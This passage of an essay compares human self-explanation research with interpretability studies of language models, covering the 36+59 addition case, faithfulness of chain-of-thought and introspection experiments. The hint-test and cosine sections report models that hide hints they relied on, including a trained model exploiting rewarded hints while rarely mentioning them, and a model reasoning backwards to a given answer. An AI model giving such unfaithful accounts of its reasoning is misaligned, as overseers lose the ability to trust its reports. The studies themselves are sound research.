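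They argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, since all the learning happened in the added network. A reviewer pointed out that they had not tried this. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. Even so, the model walks correctly with insides that are plainly wrong for a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommends testing whether a random connectome could produce the same behaviour. The shuffled runs of Shiu's original model were a test of this kind. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, told the same publication that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a fly.

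### What a perfect simulation leaves out

The 6502 simulation has none of these faults, because its parts and connections are right as well as its output. Researchers can use it to find out what would happen if any particular transistor broke, which is much of what Woodward asks of an explanation. But they have to think of each question first, and can only test them one at a time.

Suppose someone uses the simulated chip to add 5 and 3. She can read the voltage on every wire until 8 appears, but the record doesn't show which voltages matter or what they represent. She could test all 65,536 pairs of eight-digit binary numbers and find that the chip adds every pair correctly, still without knowing how. Once she understands how a 1 is carried from one column to the next, she can see why the chip adds them all correctly and what will go wrong if one column loses its carry. The simulation contains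 everything she needs to discover this, but she can explain the addition only when she can identify the parts that matter and say what they do. Pugliese and colleagues likewise had a simulation that produced a rhythm before they could explain it. They found the explanation by removing nearly all the neurons from the simulation.

Such a short account may not always exist. Timothy Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that what it learns is stored in millions of weights. They suggested that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the resulting brains. Those rules would give neuroscientists a good historical explanation. Someone who wants to know how a trained network recognised a particular cat would still need a constitutive explanation, though she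 may need to understand only the part of the network that made the difference.

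## People and language models explaining their own answers

Researchers can ask a person why she made a choice or a language model how it got an answer, which they can't do with a fly or a microprocessor. Both usually reply readily. Experiments since the 1970s have found that many of these explanations sound plausible but are wrong about the cause.

### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers in a shop asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

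In another of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and later did a word association task in which they had to name a detergent, among other things. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight cues of this kind, the frequency of the answer the researchers were looking for rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

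These reasons may have been true. About half of the cued students who gave such an answer would have given it anyway, and no cue would have led a student who had never heard of Tide to name it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cue. But a mother's choice of detergent can't explain why students who had learned the cue gave the answer twice as often as those who had not.

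Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, much as an observer would, without consulting any memory of how they reached it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students read a long file on a woman applying for a job. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence them. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

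| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a correct report is evidence that someone is aware of an influence only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

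### A swapped photograph

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which individuals it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people giving a wrong explanation. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table, and on some trials asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and for three pairs the experimenter handed over the photograph the participant had rejected.

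Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out that people noticed but were afraid to say so. The same group later secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

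People were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had made. Some cited a feature that belonged only to the woman they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which can't have been the reason for their original choice. A few instead praised the smile of the woman in the photograph they were now holding, although she looked solemn, so they had kept some memory of their original choice.

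Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, point out that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but had no research programme that continued their work. The experiments with swapped photographs offered such a programme. They show that a false explanation can sound just like a true one, but they don't show that people's ordinary explanations are false.

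### The shovel and the snow

Johansson and colleagues could show that an explanation was wrong, but they didn't know the right one. In split-brain patients, experimenters can show that an explanation is wrong and also know the right one. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where the eyes are looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

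In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's foot to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, too briefly for him to move his eyes, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the chicken foot went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

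The hemisphere that spoke had seen the hand choose a shovel, but had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for whatever the person finds himself doing. This is a lot to conclude from very few patients, all with unusual brains. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two split-brain patients who could respond to objects on either side with either hand or in words, so the separation between the hemispheres may be less complete than usually described. But P.S. clearly gave a confident explanation that left out the snow.

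### When people are right about themselves

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 and in a 1984 book. They argued that people can report whatever they are paying attention to during a task, and can usually still report it just afterwards. A woman who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can say "four sixes are 24, carry the two" as she goes, but she can't say how she knows that four sixes are 24, because the answer comes straight from memory. If someone asks her later why she did it that way, she may have to answer by theorising about herself. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this kind.

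In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies to test whether asking people to think aloud changes how they think. People who simply voiced their thoughts did about as well as people who worked in silence, but asking people to explain their thoughts changed their performance.

Other critics questioned the evidence against self-knowledge. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the job-application study and found clear signs that readers had some access to their own reasons. The original correlations are weak evidence because each compares only five averages. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that participants may have said what they thought the experimenters expected. It also argues that agreement between participants and observers could mean either that the participants were guessing as the observers were, or that they knew their reasons and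 the observers guessed well. The second explanation works for the intelligence ratings, where both groups were right, but not for the likeability ratings, where both made the same mistakes.

In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a subtler problem with the stocking study. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse. If so, they were right to say that they chose by quality, even though the viewing order determined which pair seemed best. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers tend to put off choosing until they have seen everything.

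### Reasons and causes

These experiments are based on the assumption that a person's reasons can cause her choices. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers denied this. Elizabeth Anscombe, A. I. Melden and others influenced by Wittgenstein held that a reason shows what someone was doing and why it made sense. If we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we understand the action, but on this view we have learned nothing about what caused it. Melden also argued that we must be able to describe a cause without mentioning its effect, and we cannot describe the wish to signal without mentioning signalling.

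Donald Davidson answered them in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that a reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action will serve it. He agreed that reasons make actions intelligible, but a person can have a reason for an action and do it for a different reason. For example, the driver may also see a friend on the pavement and want to wave to her. Both desires would make his raised arm intelligible, even if he raised it only to signal. Davidson argued that the best way to understand "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" is that this reason caused the action and the other did not.

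He replied to Melden that whether a cause and its effect seem logically connected depends on how we describe them. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, even though something did cause the fire.

Davidson's opponents can say that the driver's other behaviour shows which reason he acted on. Perhaps he went on to turn, or would have raised his arm even if the pavement had been empty. But the claim about the empty pavement is about what would happen under an intervention, and on Woodward's account causal claims are claims of this kind.

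Davidson later found a problem with his own view. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that he could let go, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for a reason. So a reason must cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say what that way is.

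Daniel Dennett puts less weight on inner causes. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if this works reliably, the thing really has those beliefs and desires, even if no separate part inside it corresponds to each one. He gives the example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program states such a rule. When the predictions fail, we have to look at how the thing is designed or what it is made of.

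A shopper chooses the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings and says she did so because they were the sheerest. Anscombe and Melden could accept this as a full explanation, because it shows what she saw in them. Davidson would accept it only if her belief that they were the sheerest caused her choice, which it may have. He could then treat her account as a sufficient explanation of the choice, but it wouldn't explain why she thought one identical pair was sheerer than the others. If the pair's position caused the belief, then the belief mediated the position's effect on her choice, and she reported the mediator but not its cause. Dennett would predict that a shopper who wants good stockings will choose the pair she thinks best. But treating her as rational gives no reason to expect a preference for the right-most pair, so he would have to explain that preference by looking at how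 people compare things.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the network had computed the sum in a different way.

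The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. The network used two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results gave 95. The same features were active in the conversation where the model described carrying.

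The researchers also found that the feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence for one of the two paths, although Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

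Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but developed its own way of adding during training. Nisbett and Wilson similarly trace some of people's mistaken self-explanations to rules that everyone in a culture knows.

The same researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out without tools, and told it that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. It had worked backwards from 4 to find a step that would lead to that answer.

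### Hints that go unmentioned

Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud more than explaining an answer afterwards, because the model uses the text as it goes. To test whether the text shows what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. In a careful version described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers take questions that the model gets right, add a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If 60 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of them, the score is 25%.

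In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that relied on one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

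Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length still did this, but less often.

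*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the text to get the answer. Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests something similar for people, who can report the steps they have to hold in mind. The 2026 review also notes that on easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

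Researchers can also intervene on the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it doesn't change, the written reasoning probably didn't affect the answer. But even reasoning that does affect the answer can be misleading. In the cosine example, the hint shaped the written steps, and the steps led to the answer. The steps were a mediator, as the shopper's belief may have been, but they did not show where the 0.8 came from.

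### How the human and machine evidence compares

| | Stated reason | Evidence that something else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | quality | People preferred the right-most of four identical pairs |
| Photographs | a feature of the face in hand | The person had chosen the other face |
| Split brain | cleaning the chicken shed | Only the hemisphere that can't speak had seen the snow |
| 36 + 59 | carrying the 1 | The researchers traced a different route |
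| Hints | an argument about the question | The model gives another answer without the hint |

The photograph and addition studies provide the strongest evidence that a stated reason is false. The stocking and hint studies mostly show that an explanation is incomplete, because a person or model can omit one influence while correctly naming another.

The hint tests have an advantage over the stocking experiment, which compared the choices of different people. Researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the hint, and the model won't remember the first run during the second. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a single changed answer could be due to chance, but researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. For the addition, they could also examine what happened inside the model between the question and the answer.

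Researchers have also applied Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers to language models. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports an experiment in which one model learned to predict its own behaviour and another learned to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information the examples didn't contain, but it struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar advantage in newer models. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a 2025 study of judgements about language in which similar models could predict each other about as well as themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

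### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can report on its own activations by adding something to them and asking the model about it. He counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, rather than come from the model reading its own earlier words. The report must also come from some internal recognition of the state, not just from a tendency to say a particular word. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that this last requirement is met.

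To find a model's pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded its activations when it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it had mentioned the word, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings, and never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

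Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to say it had meant the word. So its answer depended on both the text and its earlier internal state.

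Detecting an injection is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large models that anyone can download. One, Qwen, reported up to 54% of the injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, who may notice that something has happened and then make up what it was. The injections also had odd side effects, such as Qwen saying 29% of the time, at one setting, that it felt as if it had hands. It reported injections more often than that.

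*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism in a smaller model, Gemma. Some features in its later layers normally make it answer "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the network. Removing a direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised another model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by including in its prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

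Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often mistook these for injections, even after being told the difference. They also point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number got too high. Its report would be accurate and have the right cause, but nobody would say that the program was examining itself. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's models, which are not available outside Anthropic.

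*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers a partial answer. It identifies one set of components that affects whether a model reports an injection and another that affects where in the text the model says it happened. This shows how the report depends on the injection, though a more elaborate version of the simple program could also have such components.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed what the model did, and the researchers could decode it at the point where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

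Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar result in people. In a 1969 experiment, some participants had little justification for taking a second series of electric shocks. They learned faster than the others and had weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. The experimenters had to infer the inner change from its effects, whereas the researchers who studied the model had made the change directly.

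## A small network that adds: testing a complete explanation

Researchers could trace only part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because the model is large and does many other things. A network that only adds is a better candidate for a complete explanation. In 2023, researchers said they had fully reverse-engineered one. Their account passed demanding tests, but other researchers have since revised part of it.

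### Adding on a clock

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. In mathematical notation, 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), because the count restarts after 12. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It was a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. It receives two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer is its output.

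The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which showed that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it suddenly became almost perfect on the other pairs too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Numbers as waves

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, consecutive numbers are *w* = 2π*k*/113 radians apart, and the number *a* has coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Both coordinates rise and fall in waves as *a* goes from 0 to 112.

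The middle layers combine the positions of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the position of the sum on the circle. The last layer compares it with the position of every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

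This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With a single circle, however, the margin is tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the totals would be:

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
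| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the one that is off by 16, because a wrong answer that scores well on some circles scores badly on others.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the layer that reads the numbers, and later layers used five of them. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units followed a single frequency closely. A sum of five waves in *a* + *b* − *c* accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

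The researchers then tested the account with ablations. They measured the network's loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Replacing the 433 units with the account's formulas for them raised the loss by only 3%.

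They also used the explanation to study the jump in performance. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary performance hardly changed, but it came to depend on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, and a version restricted to those frequencies began to improve. The mechanism was therefore forming well before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. These measures could not have predicted when the jump would happen, because the researchers had to finish training to learn which frequencies to look for.

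This is a constitutive explanation of how the finished network adds. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that ablations don't explain why training produces waves, and looks for the cause in statistics of the training data. The historical explanation also involves chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that, in a simpler network, the random initial weights determine which frequencies the network ends up using.

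### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's procedure the "clock". They reported that similar networks use a different procedure, which they named the "pizza" because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoints for 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and every other pair that adds up to 1. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a different line, so a network can find the sum by averaging the two positions and checking which line the average is on.

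The clock procedure has to multiply the two numbers' waves together. A transformer can do this with attention, the part that sets how much the network draws on each position in the text. The pizza procedure needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. But it has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The pizza's score therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other:

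clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one network with attention fixed at a constant value, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. When they reduced this network to one circle, it got 32.8% of answers right and failed on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A network with ordinary attention got every answer right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on how far apart the numbers were. As the researchers moved attention from constant to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged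 the numbers in circles.

Removing frequencies can't distinguish the clock from the pizza, because both procedures use the same circles and produce the same answer. They differ in the causal role of the middle layers. Zhong and colleagues therefore needed a test that would give different results for the two.

### One procedure after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 7 + 10 on a 12-hour clock can be worked out from two remainders. Dividing 17 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing 2, 5, 8 or 11 by 3. Dividing 17 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, as does dividing 1, 5 or 9 by 4. Only 5 is on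 both lists, so 5 is the answer.

This does not work exactly for 113, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with looser groups. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that includes the right answer. Units with different frequencies have different groups, and only the right answer fits all of them well. They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern. Networks that added modulo 66, which has factors, tended to use frequencies that give exact groups. The proposal describes a pattern without specifying particular units, much as the shared description of the fly's walking circuits leaves out the particular cells.

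In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and say that the clock does not occur naturally. They looked at all the first-layer units of one frequency together, in hundreds of networks. If the attention layer had already added the angles, the inputs to these units would form a ring. In networks with either kind of attention, the inputs formed a filled disc, which is what adding the two positions produces. This was true even of a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

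If they are correct, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. The new evidence is strongest for that first step. Zhong and colleagues had measured a large difference between the outputs of their two networks, so the two may still differ in later steps.

### Measuring an explanation by a proof

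Anyone can prove how accurate the 113 network is by running it on all 12,769 pairs, without understanding how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this proof as a baseline for measuring explanations, because a better understanding of a network should allow a shorter proof of its accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program can handle many inputs at once where the explanation is correct and precise, but has to assume the worst case where it is vague. A good explanation therefore makes the calculation short and the guaranteed minimum close to the true accuracy.

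The 2024 experiments used small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs based on more understanding were shorter, and the researchers could grade an interpretation by how close its guarantee came to the network's actual performance. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, because a worst-case proof has to assume they all add up in the wrong direction. The adding network has such errors too, since five waves leave 5% of the variation in its scores unexplained. Nanda's ablations suggest that this remainder is harmless, but a proof about the intact network would still have to put a limit on it.

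In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to a pizza network. They found that its middle layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one from each unit. They used this finding to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error without testing every pair of inputs.

### Causal abstraction

A proof of accuracy concerns only the network's answers, so researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a simple model also matches what happens inside. The researcher proposes a map from the network's activations to the simple model's variables. The model explains the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the method as a common language for mechanistic claims and a protection against "just-so" stories.

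The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. Suppose a network adds on a 12-hour clock, and someone claims that a certain group of units holds the angle of the first number. She can test the claim in three steps:

1. Run the network on 2 + 5 and record the activations of those units.
2. Run it on 10 + 3, but replace the activations of those units with the recorded ones.
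3. Make the same change in the simple model. The first angle is now 60 degrees instead of 300, the second is still 90, and the total of 150 degrees is the position of 5.

If the network also answers 5, the test succeeds. If it still answers 1, the units don't affect the answer in this case. If it answers 7, the units carried the second number as well as the first. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs, and the share of matching results is the interchange-intervention accuracy. A score of 100% was meant to be strong evidence that the network carries out the proposed procedure.

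### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search the possible explanations systematically.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the interpretations that fitted the unit's activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and searching for places in the network where interchange interventions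 gave perfect results. They found 159 such places, some for each procedure.

Moore's machines showed that systems can behave alike even if they work differently inside. This case involved only one network, and the researchers could see and change every part of it. The explanations still differed on which procedure it used or where in the network it did so.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which must make it easy for a wrong explanation to fit, and networks that had to compute several gates at once did have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

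The problem also appears in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and reports that they were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Reporting only one circuit loses little if the alternatives do the same job, but it can mislead if they don't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

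### Any procedure in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more serious problem with causal abstraction. Most researchers use linear maps, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any procedure for its task if the map can be as complicated as one likes. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

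This happens because the map can do the computation that the network is supposed to do. If the activations still contain enough information to recover the two numbers, a complicated map can recover them, calculate whatever the procedure calls for, and output the result as the meaning of the activations.

The researchers tested this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The random models couldn't do this, but with a flexible map, a procedure that solves the task matched them with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

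Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that a rock implements every finite-state machine if we may pair the rock's states with the machine's states however we like. David Chalmers and others replied that the pairing must also hold under conditions that didn't occur. Causal abstraction includes that requirement, but Sutter's theorem shows that the requirement isn't enough when the map is unrestricted.

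### A dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

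The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks, then:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers first used this to check whether BERT, a language model from 2018, represents whether a film review is positive. They could decode the sentiment from every layer better than by guessing, but no layer did significantly better than random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. In a third test, the researchers decoded the latitude and longitude of places from another model's activations, and by its last layers this model did clearly better than versions with random layers.

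The words of a review contain information about whether it is positive, and some of this survives a pass through random weights. Sentiment can therefore sometimes be decoded from a random network, but it's a mistake to conclude that the network computed it.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to these results is to allow only simple maps. The proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply to linear maps. In their experiments with language models, the complexity of the map needed for a perfect match fell as training went on, so the simplicity of a successful map may be evidence. But a linear map will miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for.

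Another reply is to test explanations against their rivals with more varied interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With the rest of the network removed, A gives the right answers by itself, and so does B. Copying one unit's value from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 separates the possible accounts:

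| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A copied | Input 0, B copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| If only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| If either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

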